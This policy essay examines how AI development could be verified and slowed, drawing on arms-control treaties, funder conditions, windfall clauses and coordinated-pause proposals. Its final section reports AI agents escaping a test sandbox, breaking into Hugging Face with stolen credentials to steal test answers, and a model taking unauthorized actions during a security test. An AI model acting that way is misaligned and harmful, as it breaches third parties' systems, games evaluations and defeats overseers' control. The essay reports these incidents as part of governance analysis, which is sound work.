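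In December the commission endorsed Baruch's proposals by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the Soviet veto in the Security Council prevented their adoption. The proposals might have failed even with a fairer sequence. Soviet documents in the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* show that Stalin approved a proposal for permanent international inspection in November 1946. But he had launched a crash program to build a bomb in August 1945, and Gromyko later said he was certain that Stalin would not have given it up. Many American officials expected their monopoly to last for years, and the first Soviet bomb test, in August 1949, surprised most American intelligence and military planners.

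### Nuclear safeguards

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, has a much narrower job. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and must declare all their nuclear material and the plants that handle it. IAEA inspectors audit the accounts, take samples, and install cameras and seals. The five nuclear powers the treaty recognizes keep their weapons and have no comparable duty. In 2024 the IAEA carried out more than 3,000 checks at over 1,300 sites. It reports that 191 states had safeguards agreements in force by June 2025.

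The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) aims to detect the diversion of nuclear material before a state could turn it into a weapon. For highly enriched uranium, its goal is to detect the diversion of a "significant quantity", an amount containing about 25 kilograms of uranium-235, within one month (IAEA, 2025).

Checks on declared material reveal little about undeclared sites. Before the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors regularly visited Iraq's declared material while Iraq pursued a bomb in secret. Governments responded with the Additional Protocol of 1997, a voluntary supplement that gives inspectors more information and wider access. Inspectors did find a discrepancy in North Korea, where samples taken in 1992 did not match the country's account of its plutonium. But North Korea refused further access, left the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006.

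When the agency's board finds a state in breach, it can refer the case to the Security Council, which can impose sanctions. The board declared Iran non-compliant in June 2025, and Israel attacked the next day. The United States later joined in bombing Iranian nuclear sites. UN sanctions under six earlier resolutions returned that autumn (U.S. government, *U.S. Statement*, 2025). In November 2026 inspectors were still shut out of the bombed sites (Murphy, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites*, 2026). They had also never seen an enrichment plant at Isfahan that Iran declared in 2025, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026).

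Iran says it cannot allow unlimited inspections while it faces attack, according to Press TV's *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats* (2026). Nuclear facilities came under attack again in the war that began in February 2026, and an inspector's account of what survived could help an enemy choose its next targets. Iran may well have other motives. The IAEA has offered to adjust its methods to take account of Iran's security concerns.

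### Inspectors at the factory gate

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 required the United States and the Soviet Union to eliminate all their ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometers. Each side declared how many it had and where they were, and each sent inspectors to check the figures and watch the destruction. By 1991 they had destroyed 2,692 missiles. Thirty Americans also lived beside a missile factory in Votkinsk for thirteen years, checking what came out of the gate, while Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah, as described by Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, in *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*

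The first attempt to negotiate these inspections failed. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) recounts that in the early 1980s the United States demanded access to almost any missile-related site at any time. The Soviet Union refused, and American officials eventually realized that they could not accept their own proposal, because it would have given Soviet inspectors access to sites with secret stealth and radar technology. In the second round the Americans asked for continuous access to only one factory, where a sensor would show whether a departing missile was a banned type without revealing the design of permitted ones. Soviet leaders also came to believe that their military was resisting inspection mainly to hide waste and incompetence.

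Both sides knew this arrangement could miss violations, and it did. In 1990 East Germany, Czechoslovakia and Bulgaria disclosed that they had Soviet-supplied missiles of a banned type. The treaty set no penalties, but a party with a complaint could take it to a joint commission or withdraw at six months' notice. Inspections ended in 2001, and in 2014 the United States accused Russia of testing a banned cruise missile. Russia denied it, and the United States left the treaty in 2019. New START, the last treaty limiting the two countries' nuclear arsenals, expired on February 5, 2026, according to Global Security Review. Russia had suspended its part in New START's transparency process three years earlier, according to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *The Future of Nuclear Arms Control*.

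### Chemical weapons with inspectors, biological weapons without

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, extends inspection to private industry. Members must declare their weapons, the plants that made them, and civilian factories that handle listed chemicals. Inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) visit these factories and supervise the destruction of weapons. In 2023 the OPCW confirmed that all declared stockpiles, more than 72,000 tonnes, had been destroyed.

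The convention has been less effective against undeclared weapons. Syria joined in 2013 and gave up about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, but OPCW investigators concluded in 2020 that its air force had dropped sarin, a nerve agent, in 2017. Members suspended Syria's voting rights in 2021, a mild penalty for using a banned weapon. Russia, Syria's ally, had already used its Security Council veto to end a joint UN–OPCW inquiry. The convention also lets any member demand a short-notice "challenge inspection" of a suspicious site, but no member has done so. Andersson Sundén and colleagues observe that states don't use this right when a great power backs the suspect.

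The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, bans an entire class of weapons but has no inspectorate. Its text requires no regular declarations, and many states ignore the annual ones that members agreed to exchange from 1987. Complaints go to the UN Security Council. The Soviet Union, one of the convention's three original sponsors, violated it on a huge scale through Biopreparat, a network of laboratories and factories disguised as a civilian pharmaceutical enterprise. In 1979, anthrax from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk escaped and killed more than 60 people, which Soviet officials blamed on contaminated meat. Western governments learned the scale of the program from a scientist who defected in 1989. Russian President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the program in 1992, and no formal penalty followed.

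*Governing dual-use technologies* (2024), which draws lessons from nuclear, chemical and biological agreements, calls verification essential for judging compliance. But the chemical and biological weapons conventions are hard to compare, because a chemical arsenal weighs thousands of tonnes, whereas a laboratory can grow a pathogen from a single vial in equipment that vaccine makers also use. Inspectors might therefore have missed the Soviet biological weapons program, and the biological convention may lack inspectors partly because inspection would work badly. When negotiators proposed declarations and visits in 2001, the United States rejected the draft on the grounds that it would not catch cheats and would expose biodefense work and companies' trade secrets.

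### Why arms control is rare

The American objection combines two complaints, that inspection would reveal too little about cheating and too much about everything else. Coe and Vaynman argue that this transparency–security tradeoff is the main reason states so seldom limit their arms. Their argument has five premises:

1. Arming and war are costly, so rivals could both gain from an agreement that avoids them.
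2. A state will cheat if the advantage it expects from arming in secret outweighs the punishment it risks.
3. Enough monitoring can deter cheating, because a state can open its territory as widely as necessary.
4. Monitoring can also reveal military weaknesses, the location of targets, or other secrets.
5. If it reveals too much, the inspecting state gains more by exploiting the information than by keeping the agreement, and the other state refuses to let inspectors in.

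An agreement is therefore possible only if countries can be open enough to deter cheating without putting themselves at risk. Rivals do not need inspectors where they can see enough from outside. Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships without inspection because battleships took years to build and spies could easily count them.

The formal model has two states, and only one of them might arm. If the punishment for cheating is severe enough, that state complies when

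δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλG − k.

Here τ is the chance of detecting an attempt to arm in any one period, λ is the chance that the attempt succeeds, and k is its cost. G is the advantage of being armed over being punished, S is the two states' combined gain from an agreement, and δ is the value of the next period relative to the present one.

Suppose the two states are dividing benefits worth 20. War would leave the inspecting state with 12 and the inspected state with 6, or with 14 if the inspected state had armed first, so S is 2 and G is 8. With λ at 0.1, k at 0.1 and δ at 0.95, monitoring deters cheating if it has at least a 27% chance of catching each attempt. If inspections also reveal military secrets, they raise what the inspecting state can expect from war above 12, and no agreement is possible in the model once this figure passes about 13.3. The table assumes that this increase is proportional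 to the chance of detection and comes entirely at the inspected state's expense.

| Inspector's military gain if detection were certain | Lowest detection rate that deters cheating | Highest detection rate that is safe |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 27% | 100% |
| 2 | 31% | 65% |
| 6 | 41% | 22% |

No agreement is possible in the bottom row, because more inspectors would make the inspected state less safe and fewer would let it cheat. A better method of inspection, like the sensor at Votkinsk, moves the states from the bottom row toward the top by revealing less for the same chance of detecting cheating.

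### Testing the argument on Iraq

After the Gulf War, the United Nations sent inspectors to confirm that Iraq had given up its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. Iraq had suspended its programs by 1996 but kept obstructing the inspectors. The United States took the obstruction as a sign of guilt and invaded in 2003. An agreement in which Iraq proved it had disarmed would have been better for both governments than war. Coe and Vaynman use their theory to explain why the two governments never reached one.

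Spying from outside could not have proved that Iraq had disarmed. Iraq had hidden much of its biological program until Saddam Hussein's son-in-law defected, so American analysts reasonably gave little weight to a lack of evidence of weapons. Thorough inspections, however, endangered Saddam personally, because the United States was helping his domestic opponents to overthrow him and the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams. His palaces were large enough to hide weapons, but inspecting them would also have revealed how to get past his guards. The Special Security Office was responsible for both hiding the weapons programs and protecting him.

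The best evidence for the theory is that nearly all of the obstruction involved sensitive sites of this kind. In captured recordings, Saddam and his officials also discuss the danger that inspections posed to the regime. A government with weapons to hide might have blocked the same sites, but Iraq no longer had any. The usual alternative explanation is that Saddam was bluffing to deter Iran, but Coe and Vaynman cite research by Gregory Koblentz that found no evidence that he was.

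They also claim that the war would not have happened without the tradeoff. This is harder to accept, because inspectors returned in November 2002, entered palaces and found no active weapons programs, and the United States still invaded four months later. Coe and Vaynman could reply that a few months of access could not replace permanent inspection, especially as Saddam planned to restart the programs once sanctions ended. But openness could not have protected him if the American government wanted him gone whatever the inspectors found.

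This is also a weakness in the first premise. In 1946 Stalin wanted a bomb and the United States wanted to keep its own, so even a perfect inspection system might have changed nothing. Domestic politics can also prevent or destroy an agreement. Coe and Vaynman respond that domestic hawks have influence mainly because governments refuse the intrusive monitoring that would satisfy them, but this doesn't explain agreements that fail because a new government dislikes them.

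In principle, a trusted third party avoids the tradeoff, but in Iraq one of the rivals placed spies in the inspectorate. An assessor of AI companies would need protection against the same kind of infiltration.

### What the treaty data suggest for AI

In April 2026, the Alva Myrdal Centre, a nuclear disarmament research center at Uppsala University in Sweden, applied a broader set of precedents to AI. About 60 arms control professionals and students worked for two days with the center's database of agreements. Andersson Sundén and colleagues sorted 99 mechanisms for checking compliance, from 33 treaties dated 1959 to 2015, by who carries out the inspection: the parties themselves, a body created by the treaty, or an existing organization.

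In treaties between two states, the parties inspected each other 95% of the time, and international institutions did 4.9% of the inspecting. In treaties with more members, institutions did 47.4%. Institutions were also eight to nine times as likely to use remote monitoring, such as cameras and seals. All ten promises not to interfere with the other side's satellites and similar surveillance, and all seven bans on concealment, came from two-party treaties.

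Andersson Sundén and colleagues draw on these patterns to propose a new international inspectorate for AI with a hybrid design. A permanent monitoring network would collect data on power grids, chip exports and cloud computing use, and measurements that companies volunteer. Inspectors would routinely visit the most important sites, and would visit others when the data looked suspicious or a member asked. Unusual computing activity would automatically trigger a challenge inspection, so that no government would have to accuse a powerful rival or its ally.

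The automatic trigger is a sensible response to the chemical convention's unused inspections, though a state could still refuse to let the inspectors in. The statistics offer less support for the design as a whole, because they show which methods negotiators wrote into treaties rather than which ones caught cheats, and they leave out every negotiation that failed. The monitoring network is modelled on the 337-facility system that detects nuclear explosions, but the test-ban treaty behind that system has never entered into force. *Who Watches?*, by Chennery, Rakhmatulla and colleagues, used the same database and recommended starting with oversight of laboratories by individual governments while preparing for an international inspectorate. Another analysis from the Alva Myrdal Centre (2026) concluded that domestic politics matters most, because someone within the country has to be willing to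 accept the burdens of keeping an agreement.

### How far AI resembles a weapon

The case for comparing AI with nuclear weapons rests on hardware. Frontier training depends on specialized chips that only a few companies can make, much as a bomb depends on enriched uranium or plutonium, and the large sites that house the chips are hard to hide. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, argues that checking AI agreements could become about as manageable as checking nuclear ones was, with preparation that includes developing affordable ways to inspect chips without exposing what else they are doing.

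The objection is that a trained model is a file, so inspectors could never be sure that a company had deleted its last copy, the way they could be sure a missile was gone after watching it being cut up. BISI's *Emerging Technology and the Decline of Arms Control Verification* adds that a software update can create new capabilities with no visible change to any building. Speed makes the problem worse, because the 26-day training run worked out earlier would finish within the month that the IAEA allows itself to detect missing uranium.

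Civilian use is a second difficulty. A data center is as easy to count from outside as a battleship, but its use is as ambiguous as that of a 1930s aircraft factory, which could switch from airliners to bombers. Governments limited battleships but failed to limit military aircraft. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) explains that inspectors have to look more closely when military and civilian uses look alike, and that a closer look exposes more secrets when a technology is used throughout the economy and the armed forces. AI has both problems. An inspector might see customers' data or a model valuable enough to steal, as well as rival military projects.

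Private ownership has more mixed effects. Chemical companies have been subject to international inspections since 1997, and Coe and Vaynman argue that civilian sites are safer to open than military bases because they usually hold fewer defense secrets. That advantage shrinks as armed forces come to depend on civilian AI companies. Inspectorates would also struggle to hire. Andersson Sundén and colleagues put the pay of nuclear and chemical inspectors at $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers at AI companies may earn $500,000 to $3 million.

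Zaidi and Dafoe note that once a state can retaliate after any attack, more warheads add little, so it can tolerate some uncertainty about its rival's arsenal. AI, by contrast, has no obvious point at which more capability stops being useful. The gain from cheating on an AI agreement (Coe and Vaynman's G) could therefore stay large, and the agreement would then need a higher chance of detection than many nuclear treaties did.

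The nuclear comparison is therefore strongest for limits on large new training runs, where inspectors would have chips and buildings to check. Rules about existing models, or about research that needs little compute, look more like the ban on biological weapons. Verification methods and legal powers take time to develop, so Baker recommends building an incomplete verification system in advance, with gaps that governments could close quickly once they had the political will.

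## Funders that attach conditions to their money

A funder can impose safety rules without waiting for a treaty or a law. In the 1970s, the main American funder of medical research did this for an entire new field by attaching conditions to its grants.

### The recombinant DNA guidelines

Scientists make recombinant DNA by joining genetic material from different organisms. By the early 1970s they could put it into bacteria, often *E. coli*, which lives in the human gut. Some feared they might create a new disease. More than 140 biologists met at Asilomar, California, in February 1975 and agreed on principles for containing the risk. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which paid for most of this research in the United States, turned the principles into detailed guidelines.

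NIH (1976) announced that its guidelines for recombinant DNA research would govern its own laboratories and those of its grantees and contractors from the day they were released. The guidelines set four levels of containment, and the highest required airlocks and protective clothing. Each institution needed a committee to certify its facilities, and researchers had to report serious accidents. A national advisory committee oversaw the rules and met in public. Researchers who broke the rules risked losing their NIH money. Martin Cline, a blood specialist at the University of California, Los Angeles, lost several grants after he put recombinant genes into two patients abroad in 1980 without approval.

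NIH could also revise its conditions more easily than Congress could amend a law. According to the National Library of Medicine's *The Controversy over the Regulation of Recombinant DNA Research, 1975-1981*, NIH relaxed the rules for *E. coli* in January 1979, after experiments had caused no harm. The same revision made institutions responsible for enforcing the rules on their own researchers. The biochemist Erwin Chargaff had already objected to a similar conflict of interest, since NIH was regulating research that it also funded.

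The guidelines did not bind researchers who took no NIH money. Between 1976 and 1979 members of Congress introduced twelve bills to regulate the research, but none became law. The gap mattered little at first because few private laboratories used the technique, and the Food and Drug Administration and other agencies used their existing powers to make them comply. The city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, halted the research in the summer of 1976, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Red Tape and DNA*, and a citizens' board then recommended allowing it under the NIH guidelines. In 1977 the city made the guidelines binding on all research in laboratories within its limits, regardless of who funded it.

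Federal grant-makers have long governed researchers through their funding, as Bloomfield argues in *Republic of Science Grants*, but this still leaves a gap for privately funded work. A May 2025 executive order on experiments that make pathogens more dangerous lets agencies bar violators from federal life-science grants for up to five years. For privately funded work, the order only tells officials to develop a strategy and propose legislation if they lack the necessary powers.

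### Who pays for frontier AI

Almost all frontier AI falls into that gap, because companies pay for it with private money, and public subsidies are much smaller. *The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation* (2026) cites Beijing's city government, which spends 100 million yuan (about $14 million) a year on compute for companies that offer large AI models. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, reports that Anthropic spent $5.0 billion on short-term compute in the third quarter of 2026, or about $14 million every six hours.

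Philanthropists had more influence when AI companies were small. In 2017 the grant-maker Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million, and its director joined OpenAI's board. When Anthropic first sold shares to the public in November 2026, it raised a record $81.34 billion, about 2,700 times as much (Xinhua, *U.S. AI startup Anthropic floats shares on Nasdaq with record IPO*, 2026).

The new shareholders can do little to set conditions. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the founders' company has 50.1% of the votes on general matters, and strategic business partners mostly hold non-voting shares. A trust whose trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic chooses most of the board. This structure protects management from shareholder pressure, whether shareholders want to reverse a costly safety decision or demand more caution.

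Lenders can write safety terms into a loan and demand early repayment if the borrower breaks them. Banks coordinated similar terms in the Equator Principles of 2003, agreeing to finance large projects only if borrowers met shared environmental and social standards, though four of the largest American banks left in 2024. Insurers could add another check, and *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) considers using their ability to gather information about the risks they cover.

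Cloud providers have the most immediate leverage, since they could cut off the compute a developer is using. By November 2026 Anthropic had committed to spend $895.4 billion over about two decades, nearly all of it on compute and infrastructure, including $121.3 billion on Google's cloud. But Google also competes with Anthropic, so any safety condition it set could look like an attempt to slow a rival. The commitments also make a long pause harder, because Anthropic has to keep earning enough to pay for them.

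The best-known recent conditions that funders have set for AI companies reward growth. In 2025 SoftBank, a Japanese investment group, agreed to invest up to $40 billion in OpenAI, with the right to halve the sum if OpenAI did not restructure by the end of the year. The chip designer Nvidia announced plans to invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI in stages, as new data centers with Nvidia chips came into use. When Microsoft and Nvidia agreed to invest up to $15 billion in Anthropic that November, Anthropic committed to buying $30 billion of computing from Microsoft, according to AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview*. There appear to be few public examples of investors tying such payments to a safety test, although most investment contracts are confidential.

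### Cheap compute in return for safety

A government or cloud provider could instead offer cheap compute to developers that spend more on safety. The condition is essential, because cheap compute alone can make a race more dangerous. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, model developers that divide their compute between safety (X_s) and performance (X_p). Better performance raises a developer's chance of winning but can also make its system harder to keep safe. The odds that a developer avoids causing a disaster are

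odds = A × X_s^α / p^θ, where p = B × X_p^β.

Here p is performance, α and β measure how quickly safety and performance improve with more compute, and θ measures how much harder safety becomes as performance rises. A and B are constants.

Suppose α and β are both 0.5 and a developer has an 80% chance of avoiding disaster. Compute then becomes so cheap that the developer uses four times as much for each purpose. If θ is 0.5, that chance rises to 85%, but if θ is 1.5, it falls to 74%. For identical developers, Jensen and colleagues found that cheaper compute makes disaster more likely whenever θ is greater than α/β.

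They also found that a very large subsidy for a single developer makes disaster unlikely, because rivals can no longer compete and the favored developer can concentrate on safety. A smaller subsidy may do harm, even if it goes to a developer somewhat more cautious than its rivals.

Developers could get around a subsidy for safety work alone. Suppose the developer in the example uses 10 units of compute for safety and 90 for performance, and a funder offers to pay for the 10. The developer can spend the money it saves on 10 more units for performance. If θ is 1.5, its chance of avoiding disaster then falls from 80% to just under 79%.

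The funder could avoid this by paying only for safety work beyond what the developer did before. It would then need to see the developer's accounts and check how it used its chips, since the same chips can be used for safety work or other work. The obvious alternative is to penalize unsafe development. Jensen and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Han and colleagues in which both penalties and rewards reduced risk under some conditions, but penalties, unlike rewards, could hold back innovation too much.

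### Sharing the winnings

A windfall clause reduces the temptation to race by making the prize smaller. Developers that sign the clause promise to donate a large share of any extremely large profits from AI to good causes. O'Keefe and colleagues proposed the idea in 2020. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) adds it to the 2013 race model, in which enmity (e) measures how much a team dislikes losing to a rival.

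Let τ be the share of the prize that the teams pledge. Let w be how much they dislike giving it away, from 0 if a donation is as good as keeping the money to 1 if it is as bad as a disaster. The clause replaces e with a lower effective enmity:

e × (1 − τ) / (1 − τw).

The table applies the clause to the earlier example of two teams, with capabilities of 1.4 and 1.1, enmity of 1, and w at 0.2.

| Share of prize pledged | Leader's safety level | Leader's expected payoff | Rival's expected payoff |
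|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0 |
| 25% | 0.38 | 0.36 | 0.08 |
| 50% | 0.54 | 0.49 | 0.22 |
| 75% | 1.00 | 0.85 | 0.60 |
| 100% | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.80 |

The leader gains by giving away most of the prize because the race becomes much less likely to end in disaster. The rival also has less reason to cut safety, since it benefits from the leader's success. The smallest pledge that produces complete safety is about 74.5%, and the leader gains nothing by promising more.

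When teams know each other's capabilities, the leader benefits from some version of the clause if w is at most 1/(1 + s), where s is the leader's safety level without the clause. In this example the limit is 0.77. The limit is higher in more dangerous races, so the clause is most attractive where it is most useful. But a leader already far enough ahead to be completely safe would only lose money by signing.

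Bova and colleagues suggest that the clause take effect only if every competitor signs, which makes it a kind of conditional commitment. They acknowledge that the winner might become powerful enough to ignore the contract. They also assume in their model that the winner can divide the prize. A company can donate profits, but a government racing for military superiority has nothing similar to share.

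OpenAI once had a similar arrangement. From 2019 it capped its first investors' returns at 100 times their investment, and anything above that was to go to its nonprofit parent. It dropped the caps in its 2025 restructuring, which SoftBank had required before it would invest the full amount. Investors have good reason to resist a windfall clause, because the donations would reduce their returns.

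### What Anthropic told its investors

A company that offers shares to the American public must also disclose its business, finances and main risks in a registration statement filed with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Investors can sue if the statement misrepresents or omits important facts. The SEC reviews the statement but does not vouch for its accuracy. Anthropic submitted a confidential draft in June 2026, and the public first saw the statement on October 26.

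Anthropic revised its statements on automated AI research twice in the next fifteen days. Under its safety policy, the company meets the threshold for AI-driven acceleration if it observes or expects two years' worth of normal progress in one year, with AI plausibly responsible for a substantial part of the speedup. In October it warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterward. On November 2 it added that this had already happened, and that it might "imminently meet" the threshold. On November 10 it said it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models.

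Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, compared the three versions and found no separate announcement of the decision in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page two days later, so the place to learn about an important safety decision was investors' paperwork. Other facts in the October filing were less new. It put Claude's share of the company's code at about 90%, but Anthropic had already said in September that Claude led a quarter of the work on its next models, according to KSL's *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*.

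The filing didn't say which future models Anthropic meant, how much acceleration it expected or when. METR, which had seen an unredacted risk report from August, calculated that the report's figures implied progress at 1.97 times the normal rate, just below the threshold. Anthropic removed forecasts for future models from what METR could publish, saying it wanted to withhold information that could speed up other developers. Outsiders therefore can't check the forecasts behind the decision.

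Even without those details, the filing could encourage a race by giving rivals a reason to hurry. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) reads it as a message to investors that Anthropic will lose to its rivals unless it achieves recursive self-improvement, and that it will not pace development unilaterally.

Securities law also provides only patchy information about safety. It covers what matters to investors, so a danger to everyone else counts only if it could affect the company's value. Disclosure also depends on where a company gets its money. SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI, went public in June 2026, but OpenAI has delayed its offering, probably until 2027, according to *Anthropic Is Pressing on With Thursday IPO, Despite a Spooked Market* (Barmann, 2026).

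### Whether developers could find money elsewhere

If one investor refuses to fund unsafe work, another can usually take its place. Shortly before Anthropic submitted its draft IPO filing, it raised $65 billion from private investors at a valuation of $965 billion, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic files confidentially for an IPO, potentially beating OpenAI to Wall Street*. Some investors pressured the company in November, but their concerns were the company's valuation and slowing revenue growth, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic* (2026). The week after Anthropic announced it had met its acceleration threshold, its shares sold for $83 each, above the marketed range of $70 to $78.

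Compute suppliers are harder to replace. Jensen and colleagues point out that a supplier with market power can influence how safely developers behave. Losing one could be expensive, judging by Anthropic's accounts. Compute bought at short notice cost Anthropic much more than compute under long contracts, and this was one of two main reasons it went from an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter of 2026 to a loss of $567 million in the third. A developer could probably survive losing a large supplier, but its progress might slow.

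A dominant supplier could also set the same condition for every customer, so that none would fall behind by accepting it. This would come closest to what NIH did. But chip companies and cloud providers, unlike NIH, make money from faster research, and several own shares in the developers they supply. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) reports that Google was also planning to raise $80 billion for its own AI expansion. Suppliers are therefore unlikely to restrict their best customers unless a government makes them, as the United States already does with chip exports to China.

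Funders might accept a condition about disclosure more readily than a limit on speed. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) argues that investors have bet on speed, but it also suggests questions that an investment fund could ask a developer. Who inside the company can stop a training run? Who outside checks the decision, and what can they do if they disagree? What happens when AI builds AI faster than anyone can check it? A lender or investor could require public answers before paying. The answers would reveal little about the developer's capabilities, so they would be less likely than a progress report to provoke a rival. But the requirement wouldn't slow development unless the contract also gave someone outside the company the power to stop it.

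## Agreements among the companies themselves

Even without pressure from lenders or shareholders, developers could sign a contract with one another that gives an outsider the power to stop a training run. In 2026 the heads of the leading companies publicly agreed that AI should advance more slowly, and OpenAI and Anthropic each paused some of their work. Consumers sued both companies and two rivals, accusing them of conspiring. But by early December no group of companies had announced an agreement limiting how fast its members may develop AI.

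### A plan for pausing together

In 2023 Alaga and Schuett, in *Coordinated pausing*, proposed that all frontier developers stop certain work whenever one of them discovers a sufficiently dangerous capability. Their scheme has five steps:

1. A developer or an auditor tests a frontier model for dangerous capabilities, such as finding software vulnerabilities or helping to make biological weapons.
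2. If the model fails, its developer stops training it and stops developing and deploying similar models.
3. The other developers learn of the failure and stop work on similar models too.
4. The developer isolates the model, investigates why it failed and adds safeguards, preferably under outside supervision.
5. Work resumes only once the model meets a safety threshold, which may be stricter than the one that triggered the pause.

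Developers would also restrict access to similar models already in use and stop publishing related research. They could not release frontier models for anyone to download, because nobody can recall a downloaded copy. Alaga and Schuett left the hardest definitions open, including how dangerous a capability must be to trigger a pause and how similar another model must be for the pause to cover it.

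They describe four versions of the scheme:

| Version | Who tests | Who alerts the other developers | Who decides when work resumes | What deters cheating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pausing | Developers, outsiders or both | The developer, by publishing results | Each developer for itself | Public pressure and whistleblowers |
| Pausing agreement | An auditor | The developer whose model failed | The developers together | Penalties in the contract |
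| Mutual auditor | One auditor for all | The auditor | The auditor | The auditor's monitoring, backed by contracts |
| Legal requirement | An auditor | A regulator | A regulator | Fines |

Alaga and Schuett consider the mutual auditor the best compromise between what is desirable and what is achievable, but eventually want a legal requirement. A contract alone is weak because a developer can break it and pay the penalty, so they suggest tying penalties to revenue. They also worry that developers might train models to pass the tests, or deploy a different version from the one the auditor examined. A paused developer might keep improving its methods on small models and then leap ahead when the pause ends.

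The alert in the third step also reveals a rival's progress, so it could prompt a developer outside the scheme to speed up, as in Ding's model. The auditor could avoid this by alerting members confidentially, but the public would then have no way to check that the pause had happened.

### The Seoul commitments

In May 2024, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul, and four more joined later. The original signatories included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the Chinese developer Zhipu AI. Each company promised to publish a safety framework by February 2025, defining the level at which it would consider risks intolerable. Each also promised not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risks below that level.

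The commitments were a shared promise to stop, but each company set its own threshold, nobody was responsible for checking compliance, and there was no penalty for breaking the promise. By METR's count, 12 of the 20 companies had published a framework by March 2025, and xAI's was only a draft. That August, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google DeepMind of violating the commitments by releasing Gemini 2.5 Pro without promptly publishing details of its safety tests. Google said it was honoring them. The dispute went no further because the commitments had not established a body to settle it.

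Anthropic had made a firmer promise in 2023, to pause training if a model's capabilities exceeded what the company's safeguards could handle, whatever its competitors did. It dropped that promise in February 2026, and under its revised policy, whether it delays a dangerous model depends partly on whether it is ahead of its rivals. The company reasoned that if careful developers stopped alone, less careful ones would determine the pace of development. That reasoning describes a race fairly, but it is hard to reconcile with the Seoul commitments, which made no exception for competition.

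### From a conditional promise to a public statement

In June 2026 Anthropic partly replaced the abandoned promise with a conditional one, to slow or pause if its rivals verifiably did the same. It argued that a pause by one company would change which company led without producing the wider deliberation society needs. The commitment is too vague for a rival to act on, because Anthropic did not name the rivals, say how long it would pause or specify what evidence it would accept. It also acknowledged that the systems for verifying a pause did not yet exist.

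On July 28, employees of several frontier developers published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the U.S. government to back an international effort to build "the technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace the frontier" in automated AI development. They did not ask any company to slow down at that point, propose a speed limit, or say what should trigger one.

The statement had 1,224 signatures when Mowshowitz wrote about it the next day in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, and Fist and Khan later put the number above 1,300. The signers included Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao and Google DeepMind's head of AI safety, Anca Dragan. An early count, based on rough staff numbers from LinkedIn, found that 9.8% of Anthropic's employees had signed, compared with 3.3% at OpenAI and 1.9% at Google DeepMind. Mowshowitz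 noted that SpaceX, which owns xAI, was missing, though Fist and Khan later found signers at every American frontier company.

OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the statement. Nolan (2026) reports in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that the companies wanted neutral, government-backed guidance that would hold all of them to the same rules at the same time. Jason Wolfe, a signer from OpenAI, wanted to start with more disclosure about training, internal use of models and the pace of progress, but said transparency alone would not solve an international race.

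Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, complained that the wording played down the danger, since "emerging risks" could mean either today's security failures or the replacement of humanity by machines. Mowshowitz replied that the ambiguity was deliberate, because it let people with different fears sign the same request. But an agreement to slow down would have to specify which risks justify it, and the signers may not agree on that.

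### Pauses that companies made alone

The statement came a week after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped from a test environment. Two models, the newly released GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research system, had been taking a cybersecurity test when they found an unknown vulnerability that let them reach the internet. They then used stolen credentials and other flaws to break into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, and steal the test's answers. Hugging Face detected and contained the intrusion days before OpenAI connected the break-in to its own testing.

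In August, OpenAI paused some AI training for two weeks. Around September 1, Anthropic disclosed that it had paused training of unreleased models for several weeks (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*). Anthropic's pause followed two incidents. In one, Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorized actions during a cybersecurity test by the U.K. AI Security Institute. Anthropic found that the model had kept treating its environment as a simulation despite evidence that it was connected to the live internet.

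Both companies used the time to add controls. OpenAI introduced monitoring that alerts staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity and pauses the model automatically if they cannot resolve the alert in that time. Anthropic cut off most outgoing internet traffic from its computing clusters and built a system that blocks apparent attempts to escape a test. It had also moved about 150 product engineers to security work from April onward.

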